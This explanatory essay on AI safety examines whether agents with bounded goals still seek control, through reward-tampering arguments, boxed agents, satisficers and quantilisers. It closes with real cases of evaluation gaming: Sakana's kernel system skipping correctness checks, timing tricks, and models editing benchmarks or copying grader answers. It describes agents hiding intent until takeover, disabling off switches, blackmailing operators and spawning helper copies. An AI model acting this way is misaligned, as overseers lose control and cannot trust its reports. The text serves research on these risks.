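By contrast, if an agent with a long horizon does anything that looks bad without taking over completely, people will shut it down and it will lose all its future rewards. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher then at Oxford, makes this argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He therefore expects such an agent to avoid doing anything that looks bad unless it can take over completely. This gives people some protection while the agent is weak, but it also makes the agent's good behaviour during that time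 poor evidence of how it would behave if it could take over.

### What the agent takes its reward to be

An agent also needs some idea of what its goal refers to. In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent with a numerical reward that they intend to track something in the world. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a designer who wants an apricot on a plate and sends the agent a reward signal when the apricot is there. A sufficiently capable agent would have other ways to produce the same signal.

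Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would have reason to find out what its reward depends on, and then to secure it. In the interview, Cohen illustrated this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: the *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* model, in which it is the number the camera reads.

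The agent can test its models of the reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the best way to get a high reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The agent can never be certain that its reward is secure, so it always has a reason to do more. Cohen says that the agent would act to reduce its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by building defences against comets.

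Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will be operating. Suppose it earns 0.6 per round by doing its job and could earn 1 per round by controlling the camera, if the proximal model is true. It gives that model a probability of 10 per cent, and the test costs it one round's reward. With $n$ rounds left, testing is better when

$$0.1\times0.4\times(n-1)>0.6,$$

which means when $n$ is greater than 16. If the job is so easy that it already earns 0.99 per round, $n$ has to be greater than 991. An agent with a single easy task would simply do it.

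The argument has six assumptions, and each could fail:

| Assumption | A case in which it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | A system that learned one narrow task and follows a fixed routine |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent built to avoid this, which Cohen says he has designed |
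| It doesn't start out heavily biased towards the distal model | A chess program, for which "I get rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions are rich enough for it to gain control of the reward | An agent with very few actions |
| A much more capable agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible | Opponents as capable as the agent |

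A designer could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by pressing a button whenever the camera shows a false number. Cohen replies that this rules out only the simplest proximal model, because the agent could still believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He thinks many such complications might eventually bias an agent towards the distal model, and would like researchers to investigate this. Even an agent that firmly believed the distal model might seek power to make sure the world went well.

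Rival machines may not provide the opposition that the final row requires. Cohen argues that an advanced agent could offer the machines guarding it permanent maximum reward in exchange for not interfering, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This is a problem for Zador's protector robots if they too would seize control of their rewards. But the robots would also have to believe the agent would keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and Cohen's argument includes no reason for them to believe this.

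The interviewer raised a more basic objection, taken from Alex Turner and others, that a trained agent may not pursue reward. If a breeder always picks the best-performing dog in a litter, the descendants will perform well without knowing about the selection. Training may likewise produce an agent that is good at fetching coffee but does not pursue reward. Cohen answers that an agent that has to succeed at one unfamiliar video game after another must work out what counts as success in each. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goals while they work, but a weaker one for a coffee robot whose training ended before it was installed.

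*Reward Function Design* raises a related difficulty. In one common type of system, the agent judges a plan by a learned estimate of its value, not by the true reward. The two are likely to differ for unusual plans, such as covering a camera to fool it, so the agent might rate that plan badly even if it would earn full reward.

Designers may also be able to change how the agent judges its plans. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to analyse how agents could tamper with their rewards. In a post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend that an agent judge the future by its present reward function. The agent then has no reason to rewrite that function, like the coffee robot that judged its options by Monday's goal. This alone wouldn't protect the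 camera, because a present function that scores camera images would still give full marks to a convincing photograph of a coffee.

### A machine in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, an agent meant to come to believe that nothing outside its room can affect its reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero.

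$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Agent's actions}\to\text{Operator and room}\to\text{Rewards in this episode}\\
&\text{Agent's actions}\to\text{Operator and room}\to\text{Outside world}\to\text{Rewards in later episodes}
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent can affect the outside world through the operator, but only after its rewards for the episode are fixed. It can't use the outside world to change those rewards, so it has a control incentive on the operator but not on the outside world. The duration limit works here because the room also prevents the agent's actions from affecting the rest of the world until those rewards are fixed.

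But the agent has to learn its world model, so the proximal and distal problem arises again. The agent could hypothesise that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number in a memory cell on the computer. Under the second hypothesis, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the cell. Both hypotheses could fit its experience perfectly if nobody had ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the path has to be missing from the agent's world model too.

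They address this by making the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode. A model can update its representation of the outside world between episodes, when memory is unlimited, but also tracking outside events during the episode takes more memory. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells during the episode starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce this weight about a thousandfold with $\beta=0.5$, and ten billionfold with $\beta=0.1$.

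Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. They proved that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The true environment is among the models the agent considers. The agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it in practice.
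2. Every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during the episode than the true one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. In its favour, Cohen and colleagues report that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is far from showing that every dangerous model is larger than the true one.

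The result also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This is less reassuring if the operator doesn't realise which of the agent's suggestions are harmful.

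An agent with no ambitions outside the room can still cause accidents inside it. It has reason to give answers that convince the operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its proposal. The design suits only tasks whose results the operator can judge inside the room. The agent could plan a coffee delivery, but a robot that carries the coffee down a public corridor has to act outside the room before its reward is decided.

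### Whether a capable agent could do without the model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps has a world model. Even if nobody gave it one, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct one. So if control depends on a world model, engineers can't prevent it by building an agent this capable without one. For such agents, the result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

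In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a lift works three times in four. We ask a robot to make either "the lift works in at most 60 of the next 100 attempts" or "it works in more than 60" come true, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot chooses "more than 60". If we raise the number step by step, the robot switches to the other goal at around 75, which reveals the probability that the lift works. We recover a model of the whole environment by repeating this for every action and state.

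Let $p$ be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and $\hat p$ the estimate we recover. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the lift, with $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.09, and it shrinks when the agent can handle longer goals. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

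Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent has to achieve every goal immediately after a single action, it can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. But Cohen's boxed agent plans through a whole episode and does need a world model. Fetching a coffee also takes many steps, so the exception doesn't cover the coffee robot.

The theorem requires less knowledge of off switches than its title suggests. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, the formula with $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$ allows an error of about 0.021, so the agent may treat the risk as zero. To reduce the possible error to 0.002, the agent would have to handle goals of about 5,000 steps. The proof doesn't cover environments where the agent can be permanently shut down, because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and an agent that is switched off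 for good can't reach any other state.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough, but still assumed that every state is reachable.

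For bounded goals, it matters whether the agent itself is narrow or only its current task is. A machine that can do nothing except carry coffee along one corridor might manage with a fixed routine and no idea that anyone could stop it. A general-purpose assistant asked for one coffee has the same goal for the next ten minutes, but it still knows everything it learned from its other tasks. The theorem proves only that the assistant has this knowledge, not that it would use it to plan.

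### Simplifying the world instead of modelling it

An agent that understands its surroundings poorly may still have reason to control them. In *Simplifying the environment*, Kaj Sotala proposed a further convergent instrumental goal of making the environment simpler, and so more predictable, in a way that suits the agent's goals.

Suppose thirty people use the corridor between the kitchen and the office, and one delivery in ten fails because somebody gets in the robot's way. The robot could watch them for a week, learn their habits and raise its success rate from 90 to 97 per cent. Or it could lock the doors at both ends, which takes a minute, and raise the rate to 99 per cent. To choose the locks, it needs to know almost nothing about the people except that a locked door keeps them out. It doesn't even need to know about its off switch, because the locked doors also keep people away from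 the switch.

An agent can have a reason to control its environment without a specific threat in its world model. For a delivery robot, a vague belief that deliveries fail more often when people are around can be enough. A robot with a poor model may rely on locking doors more than one that can predict what each person will do. But a robot with only one cup to deliver could wait a few minutes for people to go back to their desks.

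## Agents that accept a good-enough result

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in delivering coffee 98 times in 100 if it waits for an empty corridor, and 99 times in 100 if it locks the doors. A robot that maximises its chance of success locks the doors to gain one percentage point, unless it faces a larger penalty for doing so. A robot that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success could choose either. Both robots have the same goal, one cup of coffee, but differ in how hard they pursue it.

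The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for settling on an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. Someone who buys the first pair of shoes that fits is satisficing. An agent like this seems to avoid the maximiser's endless checking, because it can stop once it is sure enough. But when several plans are good enough, the standard doesn't determine which one the agent chooses, and some of those plans may involve taking control.

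### Two agents called satisficers

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, because $0.9\times10=9$. Other people use "satisficer" for an agent that maximises a capped utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. If $x$ is the number of paperclips, the two rules are:

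$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Threshold:}&\qquad\text{accept any plan with }\mathbb{E}[x]\ge 9\\
\text{Cap:}&\qquad\text{choose the plan with the highest }\mathbb{E}[\min(x,9)]
\end{aligned}
$$

They can treat the same plans very differently:

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected capped utility |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten, with a 90% chance of success | 9 | 8.1 |
| Make ten and recount them, with a 99.9% chance | 9.99 | 8.991 |
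| Seize a steel mill and make a million, with a 99.99% chance | 999,900 | 8.9991 |
| Take a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips | 10 | 0.009 |

The agent with the cap rejects the gamble and seizes the steel mill, because the mill makes it slightly more certain to have nine paperclips. It is an ordinary maximiser whose goal has a target. The agent with the threshold accepts all four plans, including the mill and the gamble. Below, "satisficer" means the agent with the threshold.

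One reader of Armstrong's post objected that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between acceptable plans. A maximiser also needs a tie-breaking rule, but it rarely faces an exact tie, whereas a satisficer has to break a tie whenever more than one plan is acceptable. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines most of what a satisficer does.

### Becoming a maximiser

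Armstrong argued that a satisficer has no objection to turning itself into a maximiser. An agent that maximises $U$ always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a maximiser of }U\text{ exists}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a satisficer for }U\text{ exists}].$$

If a satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it could also meet that standard by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this might be much simpler than working out the plan itself. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers ban every variant of this step.

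The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable, but not that it is better than the alternatives. If making ten paperclips in the ordinary way also meets the standard, the satisficer is indifferent between the two. How simple it is for the agent to rewrite itself matters only if it prefers simple plans, which the definition doesn't require. Armstrong also set aside cases where others would punish the agent for being a maximiser. A commenter thought these cases were important, because others would oppose an attempt to take over the world but would probably grant a modest request.

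Another commenter gave an example in which the agent does have to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because they meet her target.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sally stays a satisficer:}&\qquad \tfrac12\times8+\tfrac12\times9=8.5\\
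\text{Sally becomes a maximiser:}&\qquad \tfrac12\times8+\tfrac12\times10=9
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the second option meets her target before the toss, so she rewrites herself. But she could also get 9 by deciding in advance to refuse the first prize and sticking to that decision. The problem arises because she judges each move separately. A satisficer that judges whole strategies does not need to rewrite itself here, although it acts exactly as a maximiser would, because only the best strategy meets the target.

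Penalising any excess limits how many paperclips an agent makes, but not how much control it takes to secure them. One reader suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Turning into a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would then score 0, so the agent would avoid it. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility. It could still turn into a machine that makes ten paperclips and uses every available resource to guard them, since the expected number would stay close to ten.

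Armstrong considered requiring the agent's expected utility to stay permanently above the threshold. He thought such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no new information.

### Choosing at random among acceptable plans

Turner and Tadepalli fill the gap in the definition with a satisficer that chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the options that meet its threshold. If we count plans as options, the chance that it takes control is

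$$P(\text{control})=\frac{\text{acceptable plans that involve control}}{\text{all acceptable plans}}.$$

Suppose a robot knows fifty ways to deliver coffee with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, and picks one at random. Forty of them begin by disabling its off switch, because a robot nobody can stop has time to take slow routes and try repeatedly. The robot therefore has an 80 per cent chance of disabling the switch, even though ten harmless plans were good enough. Raising the standard could increase that chance. If only 38 of the forty and two of the ten still pass, it rises to 95 per cent. Lowering the standard reduces the chance if most of the plans it lets in are harmless. With 150 more harmless plans, it falls to $40/200$, or 20 per cent.

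A satisficer that chooses at random can still disable a switch, because it chooses a plan at random and then carries it out competently. A robot that moved its arms at random would be unlikely to manage this. Turner and Tadepalli compare the satisficer's behaviour to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

They also proved a result about satisficers with many different goals. In the simplified Pac-Man game, where the ghost, the cherry and the apple have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two endings always meet a threshold of 3. In two of the six possible orders, those endings are the cherry and the apple, so the satisficer survives. In the other four, they are the ghost and one of the fruits, so it survives half the time. Its overall chance of survival is two-thirds, the same as a maximiser's, and it is never more likely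 to die than to survive.

The property behind this result is retargetability, which the theorem about minimisers also required. To state it precisely, let $\theta$ be the setting that determines what the agent aims for, such as its utility function, and let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent ends up in a group of outcomes $A$. A decision rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a swap of labels $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

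$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

If $n$ different swaps reverse what the agent favours in this way and never produce the same goal twice, at least $n$ times as many of the rearranged goals favour $B$ as favour $A$. Turner and Tadepalli showed that this holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. Satisficing is such a rule, so lowering an agent's standards doesn't remove the tendency to favour $B$.

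The result can fail if the rule considers something besides expected utility. A robot that chooses the acceptable plan most like what a human porter would do may keep choosing porter-like plans even after its utilities are swapped. The result can also fail if the agent isn't capable enough. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, most screens lie outside the first room, but a 2015 learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave that room, so changing its rewards couldn't redirect it to the others. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. If we already know a coffee robot's goal, whether it seeks power depends on which plans are good enough for that goal.

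### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed restricting the plans from which the agent draws. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, a *quantiliser*, which works as follows:

1. The designers supply a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility.
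3. It keeps the top fraction $q$, such as the best 10 per cent.
4. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original weights.

Suppose the trusted set contains 1,000 equally likely ways in which employees might deliver a coffee. With $q=0.1$, the robot keeps the best hundred and picks one. Each had a probability of 1 in 1,000 before and has a probability of 1 in 100 now. In general, if $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the trusted set and $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser takes it, then $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that the action does, which is never less than zero. Then

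$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of a plan picked at random from the trusted set. If a random trusted plan causes a disaster 0.1 per cent of the time, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ causes one at most 1 per cent of the time. The risk is as high as 1 per cent only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top tenth. A maximiser would be certain to cause a disaster if a disastrous plan ranked first. Quantilising also has a considerable advantage over a list of penalties, because the designers don't have to know which plans are harmful or why.

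Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the agent's objective, but it still does worse than a maximiser. If the trusted plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction $q$ | Average score | Highest possible risk, from a base risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy people) | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% |
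| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 100% |

Giving up 0.05 may be acceptable for an errand. The loss is much greater for tasks that people can't do, because the limit on rare harms also limits rare successes. If people would find a way to copy a strawberry cell by cell one time in a billion, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would manage it at most one time in a hundred million.

A quantiliser's safety comes from its trusted set rather than from choosing at random. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem shows that quantilisers that give every possible outcome equal weight tend to seek power much as satisficers do. Even a set based on human behaviour may be a poor one. If a fifth of the employees tape over the off switch before starting, the ceiling on the chance that a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ does the same is ten times that, or 200 per cent, so it doesn't limit the agent.

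Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent in the trusted set, so people cause it one time in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately could make each of those choices with a probability of 10 per cent and cause the disaster one time in a thousand. If it picked a whole three-step plan at once, it would cause the disaster at most one time in 100,000.

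*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It holds when the considerations missing from the written objective can make a plan much worse but only slightly better. Otherwise, the trusted plans can be harmless on average even though the top-ranked ones are harmful. Suppose the top tenth of trusted plans each do 90 units of unlisted harm and the others each do 10 units of unlisted good. The average is zero, but a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ picks only from the top tenth, so it does 90 units of harm every time.

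Carey also trained quantilisers on recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a flawed score. An ordinary learning agent exploited the flaw in all three. In the walking game, which scored a robot on how far it leaned forward, the agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than the ordinary agent at what the designer wanted in every game. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in the walking game, when they copied the top 1 per cent, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

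*Best-of-N* selection, a common way of getting better answers from language models, resembles quantilising. One model writes $N$ responses, a second model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. No response can become more than $N$ times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so $N$ corresponds to $1/q$. Because the scores may be accurate only for typical responses, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each score that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. An unusual response then needs a much higher original score to be selected.

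### The lazy agent and its helper

Designers could also penalize effort. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips in a bin, but it loses a little utility with every thought and action. It has put 32 paperclips in the bin and is 99.9 per cent sure that they will stay there. Guarding the bin day and night would raise its chance of success by 0.0009, but the effort would reduce its utility by 0.01, so it leaves the bin alone.

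But the lazy agent could avoid most of the effort penalty by renting a server and running a copy of its own program with the penalty deleted. This takes little work, so suppose the penalty for it is 0.0001. The copy guards the bin tirelessly, which raises the chance of success by 0.0009, so creating it leaves the lazy agent better off by 0.0008.

To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover more than the agent's own work:

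| What the penalty counts | How the agent could get round it |
|---|---|
| Its own thoughts and actions | Run a copy of itself |
| The work of its copies too | Write a different program |
| The work of every program it starts | Persuade a person to start one |
| All extra work that results from its choice | Delegating no longer helps |

With the broadest penalty, if guarding the bin takes 1,000 hours and each hour adds 0.00001 to the penalty, the total is 0.01 whoever does the work. But the designers need a baseline for what counts as "extra", and the penalty mustn't reward the agent for preventing other people's work, or the agent would have reason to lock them out. The agent also has to predict how long its helper will run. If it wrongly expects the helper to stop after an hour, it will count only 0.00001.

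Because the goal is bounded, the designers could use a cruder rule, a flat penalty of 0.001 for starting any helper. This would be enough because no helper can be worth more than the remaining doubt of 0.001. The designers would still have to define "helper". Armstrong thought a ban on unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to write in code. One of his readers pointed out that a self-copying machine that makes paperclips could be extremely dangerous without being close to a maximiser. Another warned that a helper might carry on unsupervised after the original agent was satisfied.

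Quantilisers may avoid the problem without a definition. MIRI notes that building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If people in the trusted set hand their task to a maximiser one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ does so at most one time in 1,000. This protection depends on such delegation being rare in the trusted set, and it would be common if the set were drawn from engineers who hand most of their work to software agents.

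### Aiming at a level

Some recent designs don't maximize anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives an agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable expected totals. The agent works out which expected totals it could still reach after each action, then randomizes among actions so that its overall expected total falls within the aspiration. Suppose the aspiration is an average of 9 to 11 paperclips. The agent can average anywhere from 4 to 8 with a small machine, and from 12 to 20 with a large one. It can choose between the machines with equal probability, aiming for 8 with the small one and 12 with the large one, for an average of 10.

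A successor that made as many paperclips as possible would miss this aspiration by making too many. But an average of 10 is compatible with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips, so the range alone doesn't rule out extreme plans. The method allows aspirations for several quantities at once, so designers could also limit the agent's energy use.

Other researchers study agents that have to learn which actions are good enough. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on a rule that stops exploring as soon as the agent finds an action that beats its target level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines what happens when no action can. The rule values each action by the share of past trials in which the agent chose it, multiplied by how far its average reward is above or below the level $S$:

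$$\text{value of }a=\frac{n_a}{N}\,(\bar r_a-S)$$

Suppose an agent has tried action A 90 times, with an average reward of 0.75, and action B ten times, with an average of 0.90:

| Level $S$ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ | $0.1\times0.20=0.020$ | A |
| 0.95 | $0.9\times(-0.20)=-0.180$ | $0.1\times(-0.05)=-0.005$ | B |

The agent sticks to the familiar action if that Level is within reach, even though the other action looks better. If the level is out of reach, it favours whatever it has tried least and never stops exploring. A robot that must be 99.99 per cent sure of delivering coffee, in a building where ordinary methods give 99 per cent, could therefore keep trying new things indefinitely, including locks and off switches. Setting a realistic level is part of making such an agent safe, and the 2026 paper also studies ways of adjusting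 it from experience.

An agent can also undo its limit by adjusting what it counts as good enough. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) uses the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of changing aspirations. When the agent in the paper can do better than its current aspiration levels, it raises the level for its most urgent goal. If it can't raise any level, it keeps them where they are and breaks ties by a fixed order of priorities, or chooses a cautious standby option when it is very uncertain. Armstrong's satisficer lacked such an explicit tie-breaking rule. But an agent that raises its aspirations whenever it can moves towards a maximum, and this one stops only because the model has a finite number of levels.

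*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that satisfices only in part. It steers a language model's responses by maximising one main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this prevents the model from over-optimising a flawed score. The main objective has no level that counts as enough, so any protection has to come from the thresholds.

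Telling a system to hold a level doesn't guarantee that it will. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks of this kind in ten runs of 100 steps each. In one task, a quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model could add to it to keep it near a target. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but lost 110 points at every step when the level was 11 units too high. The models could manage one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target.

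The models lost points by doing so, which means they weren't exploiting a loophole in the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the pattern as a drift towards maximising a single quantity, but they also suggest that the models may have been repeating their own earlier actions. In that case, the runaway numbers would come from imitation rather than a tendency to maximise. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so current systems might behave differently.

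## What AI systems given limited tasks have done

The language models in *BioBlue* lost points by overshooting their targets, so overshooting wasn't a means to the goal the researchers gave them. A case is good evidence that limited goals give reason for control only if it meets three conditions:

- The system has a limited objective, such as completing one task.
- It could have finished without the extra control.
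- It sought the control because the control would help it finish.

If a task is impossible without extra control, seeking that control may just be part of doing the task, as with copying a strawberry. It is also hard to know what a trained system's objective is. We can read its instructions, but we have to infer from its behaviour whether it was trying to follow them, get a high score or do something else.

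### A chess engine rewarded for moving its king

A programmer modified Stockfish, a strong chess program, to score positions by how far its king had advanced, hoping to produce games in which the king came out early. When the program searched only a few moves ahead, it advanced the king immediately. When it searched further, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king late in the game, once this was safer.

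A king can advance at most seven rows, so the objective has a maximum. Searching further ahead let the engine foresee what the opponent would do to an exposed king, without changing the objective. The engine also seemed to protect its queen, although the programmer believed the new score gave pieces no value of their own. Both habits look like ways of seeking control to achieve a limited goal.

However, the score still treated checkmate as infinitely good or bad. An engine that finds a forced checkmate will choose it over any number of steps by its king, so some of the attacks may have been ordinary attempts to win. It is also unclear whether marching straight up the board would have worked against a good opponent, and the programmer was recalling the project eight years later. The example is suggestive, but a proper experiment would need to remove checkmate from the score and record many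 games. The engine would still have some reason to avoid being checkmated, because a king can't advance after the game ends.

### Faster code and altered measurements

Asking a system to make a program run faster is similar to asking it to finish a job as quickly as possible. The system can improve the program or interfere with the clock.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its "AI CUDA Engineer", which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code, but outside testers couldn't confirm this. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers.

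Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of such loopholes. On 200 standard tasks, a system that drew on several models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When the researchers left out the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. Some tasks included redundant calculations that a program could skip, so not all of the fake speed-ups involved tampering.

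Other systems did some of their work where the timer didn't count it. The timer in *CUDA-L1* (2025) measured only the chip's main queue of work, and the system learned to move calculations into other queues. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), some programs returned placeholders during the timed run and did the calculation only when the checker compared the answers.

These cases don't show that a model sought control because it expected control to help. Sakana's system generated many programs and kept the ones that scored well, and CUDA-L1 used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Either process can produce a program that gives misleading timing results without the model having planned it.

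Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested models that had already finished training. Each model worked alone in a sandbox, with instructions to complete a task and no mention of cheating. One group of tasks asked for faster code, and the others involved processing data, searching logs and reconstructing files. Thaman counted how often a model exploited the evaluation, for example by editing a benchmark, skipping required steps or reading answers from a file it was not meant to use. The rates for some of the thirteen models, in per cent, were:

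| Model | Tasks to make code faster | All standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 15.8 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

In one reasoning trace, a model wrote that changing the number of iterations in a benchmark would raise the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. It called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm" and altered the measurement to score well.

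The models could usually have finished without cheating. When Thaman protected the evaluation files and checked each step, the average rate of exploitation fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. In one log-searching task, o3 copied the answers from a file that the grader used, but solved the task properly when that file was removed. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models also exploited the evaluation on GSO, a set of realistic problems in speeding up code. The behaviour can therefore occur even when tasks aren't impossible.

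The zeros for the two Claude models are important because they show that a capable model with an available shortcut need not take it. The samples were small, however, and Thaman puts the upper limit for the true rate at 1.3 per cent. Even the model with the highest rate took no detected shortcut in about five out of six standard tasks.

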